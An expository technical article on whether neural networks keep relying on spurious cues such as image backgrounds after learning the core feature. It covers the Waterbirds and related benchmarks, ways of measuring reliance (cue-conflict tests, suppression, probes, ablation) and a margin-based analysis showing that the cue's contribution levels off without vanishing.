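# Whether neural networks stop relying on a spurious cue after learning the core feature

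## The question and the concepts it needs

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. The Waterbirds dataset is the standard example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the images, while the bird itself gives it for all of them.

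Sagawa and colleagues used this dataset to train a ResNet-50, a common image network, which had already learned general visual features from other photographs. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its average test accuracy was 93.8%. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was only 6.7%, close to the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get. After 300 epochs, the network classified every training image correctly, and its test accuracy in the worst combination had risen to 60.0%. It had therefore learned something about birds, but had it stopped relying on the background?

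The 60.0% figure could mean that the network still used the background in every decision, or that it had memorised the few odd training images and recognised new ones badly. Networks often learn an easy cue first, which slows their learning of the harder feature. The question here is whether they still rely on the easy cue once they have learned the harder feature.

### Features and groups

The core feature, which some papers call the invariant, stable or signal feature, is the property of the input that determines the label, both in training and at test. The spurious cue, or shortcut, is a property that agrees with the label on most training examples but need not do so at test. In Waterbirds, the core feature is the bird and the spurious cue is the background. The agreement rate $p$ is the fraction of training examples on which the cue and the label agree. The cue carries no information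 at $p = 0.5$ with two equally common classes, or at $p = 0.1$ with ten, so a ten-class experiment at $p = 0.5$ still has a fairly strong cue.

Bird type and background define four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives their training sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The first two are the majority groups, where the cue agrees with the label. The other 240 images make up the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Average accuracy is nearly useless for this question, because a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on data with the training mix and get every minority image wrong.

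Most work on this question assumes that the core feature predicts the label perfectly. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) makes this the first requirement for its "easy-to-learn" tasks. Its running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. If the animal's shape predicted the label imperfectly, the background would add information, and an accurate classifier should use it. Continued reliance on the background is therefore puzzling only when the shape is enough to predict the label.

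### Loss, margin and the last layer

For a two-class task, write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ and the network's output as $f(x)$, a number whose sign is the prediction. The margin, $y \cdot f(x)$, is positive when the prediction is correct, and a larger positive margin means a more confident prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each of which lowers a loss. This is usually the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, which is large for confident mistakes and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

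It never reaches zero, though. Zero training error means only that every training example has a positive margin, and the weights keep changing long after that. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which is the classifier whose smallest training margin is largest among classifiers of a fixed norm (overall weight size). Weight decay counters the growth in norm by pulling all weights towards zero at each step, with strength $\lambda$. Sagawa and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.0001$ in the 300-epoch run above.

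Now split the margin. Let $\gamma_c$ be the part that the core feature contributes and $\gamma_s$ the part that the cue contributes when it agrees with the label. A majority example then has margin $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$ and a minority example $\gamma_c - \gamma_s$. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use this split to write the average loss, which in the notation used here is

$$L = p \,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-(\gamma_c + \gamma_s)}\right) + (1-p)\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)}\right).$$

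This is an idealisation, because a real network could respond to particular combinations of bird and background, and $\gamma_c$ varies from image to image. But it is a decent approximation in at least one real case, the Waterbirds dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the network's outputs for a full image are close to the sum of its outputs for the background alone and the bird alone.

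The split gives two measures of reliance: absolute reliance, which is the size of $\gamma_s$, and relative reliance, which is the ratio $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$. Suppose $\gamma_s$ stays at 2 while $\gamma_c$ grows from 1 to 10. The minority margin rises from $-1$ to $8$, so the errors on minority examples disappear even though the cue contributes as much as before.

A classification network ends in a linear layer, the last layer, which takes a weighted sum of the activations just before it, called the representation. A feature can be present in the representation while the last layer gives it little weight. Last-layer retraining makes use of this by freezing the representation and refitting only the last layer, usually on data where cue and label are balanced.

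### Why a perfect cue leaves nothing to ask

At $p = 1$ the second term of the loss disappears. The loss then depends only on the sum $\gamma_c + \gamma_s$, so a network that takes all of its margin from the background fits the training data as well as one that takes all of it from the bird. Which feature the network uses depends on which is easier to learn.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a handwritten digit placed above a photograph of a vehicle. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied on the digit alone. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which revisits the experiment, none of larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training or ensembling changed this.

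A small number of exceptions in the training data changes the results considerably. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digit as the cue. At $p = 1$ worst-group accuracy was 0%, but at $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.95$ the networks learned the core feature well. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put coloured borders around photographs from ten classes and tested on photographs without borders. Accuracy was 58.5% after training at $p = 0.95$ and 10.2%, about chance level, after training at $p = 1$.

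A network can still represent the core feature when the cue is perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a Waterbirds variant with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they put the birds on a plain grey background. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, so it probably had most of the features needed to recognise birds before training on Waterbirds. The training data still did not favour using the bird over the background. Everything below therefore concerns $p < 1$ unless stated otherwise.

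### Four things "stopped relying on the cue" can mean

1. The cue is no longer decodable: a linear classifier fitted to the representation cannot recover it.
2. The last layer no longer gives weight to the cue, whether or not the representation still contains it.
3. The network's output no longer changes when the cue changes and the core feature stays fixed.
4. Test errors no longer follow the cue, so the network does about equally well where cue and label agree and where they disagree.

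These run roughly from strongest to weakest. The output is itself a linear read-out of the representation, so if no linear classifier can detect the background in the representation, the output can hardly depend on it. The ordering is only rough because a large weight can amplify a faint trace of the background. The reverse inferences fail. A network can encode the background without using it in its output, and two last-layer weights can both respond to the background but cancel each other out. With $\gamma_c = 10$ and $\gamma_s = 2$, swapping the background moves the output from 12 to 8 without changing any predicted class.

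In that last case, the cue is harmless on clear photographs. But when a bird is half hidden by reeds and $\gamma_c$ is only 1, the same $\gamma_s$ of 2 decides the answer. Equal accuracy across groups on an easy test set is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped relying on the cue.

Decodability misleads in the other direction, because a network can represent a feature without relying on it much. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinarily trained networks with networks trained by methods designed to resist spurious cues. After they refitted the last layer on data without the correlation, the ordinary representations were highly competitive. The core feature had already been available in them, even in networks that made poor use of it. Likewise, finding the background in a representation does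 not show that the network's predictions depend on it.

A network can learn to recognise the birds in Waterbirds and still rely on the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network at $p = 0.95$, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on grey backgrounds but 73.8% on ordinary test images, about 20 percentage points lower.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the network has learned the cue first and is now learning the core feature. The table shows three possible outcomes, using invented numbers.

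| | $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_s$ | $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Slow relative decay | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Persistence | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Replacement | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In slow relative decay, the cue's contribution barely changes while the core feature's contribution grows larger than it. In persistence, the cue keeps a substantial share of the margin, either because training stops too early or because training is converging to a solution that uses the cue. In replacement, the cue's own contribution falls to about zero. All three end states have zero training error, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them.

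Published results point to more than one outcome. Truong and Truong argue that the core feature replaces the cue under moderate weight decay, but that the cue persists when weight decay is weak. Qiu and colleagues found that after the core feature was learned, the cue stayed decodable when $p$ was high and faded when $p$ was around 0.6. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, report preliminary evidence that a small network can eventually learn the core feature without forgetting the cue. A cue that is "not forgotten" could either persist or slowly weaken relative to the core feature, which is one reason papers on this subject can seem to disagree more than they do.

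### The datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues use a version in which the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the cue is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The photographs are unedited, unlike the images in Waterbirds, so the groups may differ in more than the cue. For text, Sagawa and colleagues use MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies contradictions.

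Coloured MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and comes in two versions. In the ten-class version, which *Learning from Failure* (2020) uses, the digit is the core feature and its colour is the spurious cue. As *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out, only a rule based on the digit correctly classifies both the images whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour doesn't. The older version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two classes and a quarter of its labels are flipped at random, so a rule based on shape alone can reach only 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, as *Fishr* (2021) describes, and the relation reverses at test. A network that keeps relying on colour in this version is using the better predictor in the training data, so the results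 provide little evidence about whether networks drop a spurious cue after learning the core feature.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses the type of image damage as the cue, and Truong and Truong's version uses a coloured border. Several experiments instead join two pictures, as Shah and colleagues did. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version, called Dominoes, the top image is a 0 or 1 and serves as the cue. The bottom image comes from one of two classes that are harder to tell apart, such as 7 and 9, coat and dress, or car and truck. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends the digit-and-photograph images to ten classes and adds Double MNIST, where the left digit sets the label and a brighter digit on the right is the cue.

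Two mistakes in these papers can confuse readers who check the originals. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the Waterbirds group sizes to the wrong groups, and Barsbey and colleagues swap the label and cue that Sagawa and colleagues give for CelebA.

### Notation

The symbols are even more confusing. Depending on the paper, $\lambda$ stands for the majority share, the minority share or the strength of weight decay, and $\rho$ is used just as inconsistently. An experiment at $p = 0.9$ has $\lambda = 0.9$ in Qiu and colleagues' notation and $\lambda = 0.1$ in LaBonte and Muthukumar's.

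| Paper | Agreement rate in the paper's symbols | Other uses of the same letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | $p$ | |
| Qiu and colleagues | $\lambda$ | $p$ is the number of neurons |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | $1 - \lambda$ | $\rho$ is the distribution of neurons, $p$ their number |
| Barsbey and colleagues | $1 - \rho$ | |
| Truong and Truong | $\rho$ | $\lambda$ is weight decay |
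| Sagawa and colleagues | no symbol | $\lambda$ is weight decay |

From here on $p$ always means the agreement rate and $\lambda$ always means weight decay, with every paper's figures converted to match.

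## How remaining reliance is measured

Researchers test for remaining reliance by making the cue and the core feature disagree, suppressing one of them in the input, using a linear classifier to look for the cue in the network's representation, or removing part of the network. These tests often give different results.

### An example with known reliance

Suppose a network's output is

$$f = \gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s,$$

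where $f_c$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $f_s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Let $\gamma_c = 3$ and $\gamma_s = 1$. A waterbird on water has a margin of 4 and a waterbird on land has a margin of 2. Both are positive, and the same holds for landbirds, so the network scores 100% even when every bird is on the wrong background.

But moving the waterbird from water to land halves its margin, which under the logistic loss lowers the network's confidence from 98% to 88%. The cue also decides the prediction when the core signal is weak, as with the bird half hidden by reeds. If thick fog cuts the bird's contribution from 3 to 0.5, a waterbird on land gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and the network calls it a landbird.

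The table compares this network with three others. In all four, the representation contains both $f_c$ and $f_s$, and fog cuts the core contribution to a sixth.

| $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_s$ | Accuracy when cue and core disagree | Margin change when the cue flips | Foggy bird on the wrong background | Accuracy of a probe for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 2 | wrong | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0 | right | 100% |
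| 6 | 2 | 100% | 4 | wrong | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 6 | wrong | 100% |

Accuracy depends only on which contribution is larger, so it cannot distinguish the first network from the second, which does not use the background. The margin change, which equals $2\gamma_s$ (twice the absolute reliance), does distinguish them, but it also depends on the scale of the outputs. The third network makes the same predictions as the first, but its margin change is twice as large. The relative reliance is 1/3 for both the first and third networks. The probe gives the same result for all four networks because it measures what the representation contains and does not use the last layer's weights.

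*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition of reliance that fits the margin change. A predictor relies on the cue if, with positive probability, its output differs from its average output over the cue's values with the core feature held fixed. When the cue is no longer related to the label, the predictor's mean squared error is the error of the averaged predictor plus the mean squared deviation from the average. In the example, the second term is $\gamma_s^2 = 1$. Reliance therefore increases squared error even where it does not reduce accuracy.

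### Cue-conflict tests

A cue-conflict test uses inputs where the cue points to one class and the core feature to another, and records which class the network chooses. The best-known version, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture.

Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture by turning photographs into silhouettes or edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but perhaps only because the networks had never seen such images in training. So the researchers put shape and texture in conflict instead, using style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the main experiment had classified the source images correctly.

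People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, so the architecture alone does not force a network to classify mostly by texture.

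The cue-conflict design also applies to spurious cues, although texture in ImageNet is not one, since it also helps on the ordinary test images. Accuracy on the minority groups of Waterbirds is a cue-conflict result, with the bird in place of the shape and the background in place of the texture.

The shape share is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape share as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A rising shape share during training could therefore mean that the network is learning more about shape or that it is becoming less sensitive to texture.

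Measured reliance also depends on which answers the network may give. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all their classes, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the answers were restricted to a preselected set, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Those averages imply that shape made up 16% of the correct shape or texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images. People also disagreed about what the textures were (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.29). Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark presents shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how highly the network ranks the right class among all classes.

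A conflict test also needs a control, because a network may predict the cue's class for some other reason. *UNMASK* (2026) includes one for text classifiers. It measures how often the classifier predicts a word's usual label for examples that contain the word but have a different label, then compares this with the rate when the word is absent. Only words that significantly raise the rate go on to a more resource-intensive test with rewritten texts.

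### Suppressing one feature in the input

A suppression test weakens one feature and records how much accuracy the network loses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) used this method to dispute the texture result. It raised three objections to the original experiment. The textures included colour and pieces of local shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gave texture an advantage over shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

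Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one feature at a time. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy under texture suppression and 83% under global shape suppression, but only 28% under local shape suppression, where the 20 human participants kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that this reliance depends heavily on training, since a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% under local shape suppression.

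This comparison assumes that shuffling and smoothing do equal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They computed handcrafted features for the clean photographs and found the directions that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculated $J$, the ratio of the spread between categories to the spread within them. Their index of damage is

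$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is 0 when the categories are as separable as before. Jiang and colleagues compared blur, which suppresses texture, with grid distortion, which warps shapes, at similar values of this index. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

Calibration is a clear improvement, but it may not explain why the result reversed. Jiang and colleagues also used different operations from Burgert and colleagues. At one pair of settings that they had not matched for damage, four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Calibrating the original patch shuffle would help separate the two explanations. Until then, whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture remains an open question.

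Geirhos and colleagues' finding is easier to defend as a claim about which cue a network prefers. Jiang and colleagues explain that a conflict test measures which cue determines the network's answer when the cues disagree, while a suppression test measures how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network could classify a cat with elephant skin by its texture and still need shape to recognise ordinary cats. The best defence of conflict tests is that this preference can matter in practice. Someone whose network will have to classify waterbirds on land needs to know whether it will follow the bird or the background, and a suppression test doesn't directly measure that.

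Tracking a network's reliance on one spurious cue through training is easier than comparing its reliance on shape and texture, because researchers can apply the same operation to the same images at every checkpoint and don't need to match the strength of a blur to that of a distortion. But suppressing a cue usually leaves some of it in the image, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge of their own filters, and makes the image unlike the training data. Shuffling patches, for instance, creates artificial edges, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

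Cutting an object out of an image leaves a hole with the object's outline, which can preserve the feature the cut was meant to remove. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which tests clothing images on photographic backgrounds, prevents this by filling the region with the dataset's average background.

### Conflict and suppression on the same classifier

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test at several agreement rates. They overlaid each CIFAR-10 photograph with a texture pattern that matched the photograph's class with probability $p$. They then fitted linear classifiers to seven fixed representations, ranging from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks.

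Park and colleagues used four test sets. In the matched set, texture and object agreed as often as in training, and in the conflict set they always disagreed. The third set had no overlay. In the fourth, they suppressed the object by mixing 10% of a blurred, low-resolution photograph with 90% texture. The table gives averages over the seven representations.

| Training data | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture chosen in conflict | Accuracy without texture | Texture chosen with object suppressed |
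|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.10$ (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| $p = 0.50$ | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| $p = 0.75$ | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| $p = 1$ | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |
| $p = 1$, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% | 98.1% |

Between $p = 0.10$ and $p = 0.75$, accuracy without the texture fell by only 3 percentage points, so the classifiers could still recognise the objects almost as well. But they followed the texture in six times as many conflicts. Together, the two tests show that the core feature's contribution had barely changed while the cue's had grown. Matched accuracy rose by 33 points over the same range, which would suggest improvement if it were the only measure.

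The two tests give opposite results in the last two rows. Classifiers fitted to degraded images followed texture less often than those fitted to clear images when cues conflicted, but more often when the object was suppressed. A likely reason is that the object-suppressed images, which are also heavily degraded, were more familiar to the classifiers fitted to degraded images.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, a small CNN and a ResNet-18. After training at $p = 0.10$, the networks chose the texture in 6.8% of conflicts. After one more epoch on data where texture was a strong predictor, they chose it in 82.7%. A measurement of reliance at one checkpoint can therefore quickly become out of date with further training.

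### Linear probes

Researchers measure decodability with linear classifiers called probes. They keep the network fixed and report the probe's accuracy on new images. As the first table showed, a probe can detect a cue perfectly even when the cue doesn't affect the network's output.

Probes can recover information that a real network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and records whether the output changes. The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each. It was trained to count black shapes. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the vectors of the shapes' patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer.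 In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet replacing a single shape's vector could change the answer from 1 to 2.

The evidence comes from one model and 20 pairs of synthetic images, but a much larger model gave a similar result. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a direction in the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Changing the activations along this direction had a far larger effect than changing them along any of 100 random directions. Yet a probe that read only this direction identified which of two tasks the model was doing with 54% accuracy. Probes that read random directions averaged 82.5%, and one that read all the activations reached 100%.

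*Representation Is Not Reliance* identifies the visual patterns that carry a shortcut in a model trained on biased data, and finds that they are still separable in a model trained without the bias. This suggests that a model can represent a shortcut without relying on it.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe was supposed to find node A in a diagram and report its colour. It reached 100% accuracy on patches with coloured nodes by reading the colour of whichever node was there. The remedy was to add diagrams without node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable". *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that accurate probes often rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the intended concept. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about tests for shortcuts.

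When a spurious cue is correlated with the core feature, a probe for the cue can score well by detecting the core feature instead. On Waterbirds, a probe for the background could reach about 95% accuracy on the training mix by detecting the bird. Researchers therefore need to fit and test the probe on data where bird and background are balanced. Even then, the probe shows only that information about the background is present in the network, not that the network relies on it. The same limit applies to decoded correlations in Boolean tasks and to probe errors in work on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss.

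### Removing parts of the network

Ablation means removing a neuron, a direction or a last-layer weight from a trained network and recording how the output changes. In the worked example, setting $\gamma_s$ to zero gives every clear image a margin of 3, up from 2 for a bird on the wrong background and down from 4 for a bird on the usual one. Removing a real spurious cue should likewise raise the margin on images where the cue conflicts with the label and lower it where the two agree.

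Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Waterbirds. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that re-expresses activations in a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Ahsan and colleagues ranked the units by how well their activity tracked the background, set the top 1% to zero, and passed the reconstructed activations to the unchanged last layer. With 200 labelled images per group for ranking the units, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.6%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 20.2% to 50.3%. The networks had evidently already learned to recognise many of the birds they misclassified because of the background.

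Accuracy then stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units, so the experiment doesn't show how many units carry the cue.

Ahsan and colleagues muted the autoencoder's units instead of ordinary neurons because ordinary neurons usually respond to both the cue and the core feature, and muting them would do severe damage. *NeuronTune* (2025) likewise warns that a "biased" dimension of the representation encodes more than the cue. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes how removing too much first changes which group performs worst and eventually corrupts the model.

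A neuron may also matter to the minority groups for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), zeroing one to three neurons changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups but by at most about 2 in the majority groups. The paper attributes this to memorised minority examples. A researcher looking only at minority accuracy could easily mistake these neurons for cue neurons.

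Another difficulty is that ablation can underestimate a component's importance, because the rest of the network may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers in language models partly make up for a layer that researchers have removed. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a few neurons can often account for most of a layer's compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the size of the error also depends on the method, because setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another input changes it by different amounts. These studies concern language models, and compensation may be weaker in image classifiers. It can't occur at the last layer, because there are no later layers to compensate.

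Removing one part of a network can't measure a shortcut's whole effect if the shortcut is spread through the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided four architectures into six blocks each and trained chosen blocks on data with the shortcut while the others learned from data without it. No single block accounted for all of the damage from the shortcut, and the blocks' separate contributions generally didn't add up to 100% of it.

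The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer where it is applied. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the cues are the scene and a second object. They selected images where removing the cue clearly lowered the predicted class's score, whether or not the prediction changed. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from a version of the image without the cue. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect. From around 60% of the way through the network, it typically did little because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Someone who ablated only the original location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the cue.

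Wang and Lu also compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a measure of the cue's remaining effect on the predicted probabilities, where 0 means no effect. Ordinary training gave 75.8% accuracy and a remaining effect of 0.89. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy to 89.8% but lowered the remaining effect only to 0.61. By Wang and Lu's definition, the unmodified network should score 1 rather than 0.89, so the order of these values is more trustworthy than their size. Still, the retrained network responded substantially to the background despite about 90% accuracy on the worst group, as in the worked example.

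## Why the loss stops pushing against the cue

Once a network can recognise the birds in Waterbirds, the background adds no information about the label. Even so, the logistic loss puts little pressure on the network to shrink the background's contribution to zero with further training, and the two-margin loss from the first section shows why.

The additive split behind that loss roughly held for Waterbirds. It also has some theoretical support, because the core feature and the cue end up in separate subnetworks in the small network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse.

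### The best cue margin for a given core margin

With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the two-margin loss is

$$L = -p \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s).$$

Hold $\gamma_c$ fixed and vary $\gamma_s$. A larger $\gamma_s$ raises the margin of every majority example and lowers the margin of every minority example. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance:

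$$p\,\sigma(-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)) = (1-p)\,\sigma(-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)).$$

The two values of $\sigma$ are the probabilities that the network gives to the wrong class on a majority example and on a minority example. The higher this probability is, the more the example affects the weight update.

Before the network has learned anything about the core feature, $\gamma_c = 0$ and the solution is $\gamma_s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ (all logarithms here are natural). Qiu and colleagues derive the same value for the best classifier that uses only the cue. When $\gamma_c$ is large, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so a factor of $e^{-\gamma_c}$ cancels from both sides. What remains is $e^{2\gamma_s} = \frac{p}{1-p}$, or

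$$\gamma_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Learning the core feature perfectly therefore cuts the best cue margin by half and no further. For $p = 0.9$ the values are:

| $\gamma_c$ | Best $\gamma_s$ | $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | – | −2.20 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 3.89 |
| ∞ | 1.10 | 0 | ∞ |

At $p = 0.9$ there are nine majority examples for every minority example, so the pulls balance when each minority example pulls nine times as hard as each majority example. With a large core margin, it pulls $e^{2\gamma_s}$ times as hard, which is 9 at $\gamma_s = 1.10$. Raising $\gamma_c$ further weakens every example's pull by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance.

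The floor depends on $p$ only through a logarithm. It is 0.20 at $p = 0.6$, 1.47 at $p = 0.95$ and 2.30 at $p = 0.99$. Making exceptions nine times as common, from 1% of the data to 9%, only halves the floor.

By the calculation above, the ratio $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ tends to 0 as $\gamma_c$ tends to infinity, but $\gamma_s$ itself does not, contrary to what Qiu and colleagues write. Their practical point, that a network trained for a limited time keeps a positive cue margin, still holds. In this model, even unlimited training wouldn't remove that margin.

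The cue also slows learning of the core feature by making the network confident about the majority examples. Qiu and colleagues show that when the cue margin is at its best value, the pull on the core feature starts at $4p(1-p)$ of what it would be without the correlation. It recovers only to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as $\gamma_c$ grows. At $p = 0.9$, these fractions are 36% and 60%.

### The same model over time

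Training would settle at the best cue margin if it had enough time. We can calculate how fast it gets there for a linear classifier with one weight for the core feature and one for the cue. Both weights start at zero, and both features have size 1, so the weights equal $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$. We train the classifier with the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which is almost identical to the logistic loss at large margins, and with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate.

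Nagarajan and colleagues solve this model exactly. The majority margin grows as $\ln(1+2pt)$ and the minority margin as $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$. Half their sum is the core weight and half their difference is the cue weight:

$$\gamma_c = \tfrac12\left[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right], \qquad \gamma_s = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

For large $t$, the cue weight levels off at $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same floor as before, while the core weight grows like $\ln(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,t)$. The following values for $p = 0.9$ are calculated from this model, not measured on a network.

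| $t$ | Training loss | $\gamma_c$ | $\gamma_s$ | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| $10^3$ | $10^{-3}$ | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-6}$ | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 27.12 | 1.10 | 4% |

Halving the relative reliance requires roughly squaring the training time, so it would not fall to 1% until about $t = 10^{48}$. Logistic loss changes little. The cue weight peaks at about 1.14 and settles back to 1.10, and the relative reliance at $t = 10^3$ is the same 17%.

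Because the two features are equally easy to learn, the minority margin is positive from the start of training, and this classifier makes no training errors at any point in the table. If the cue has a larger scale than the core feature, the cue's contribution rises faster, and the classifier can get minority examples wrong early on. But that contribution still cannot exceed $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

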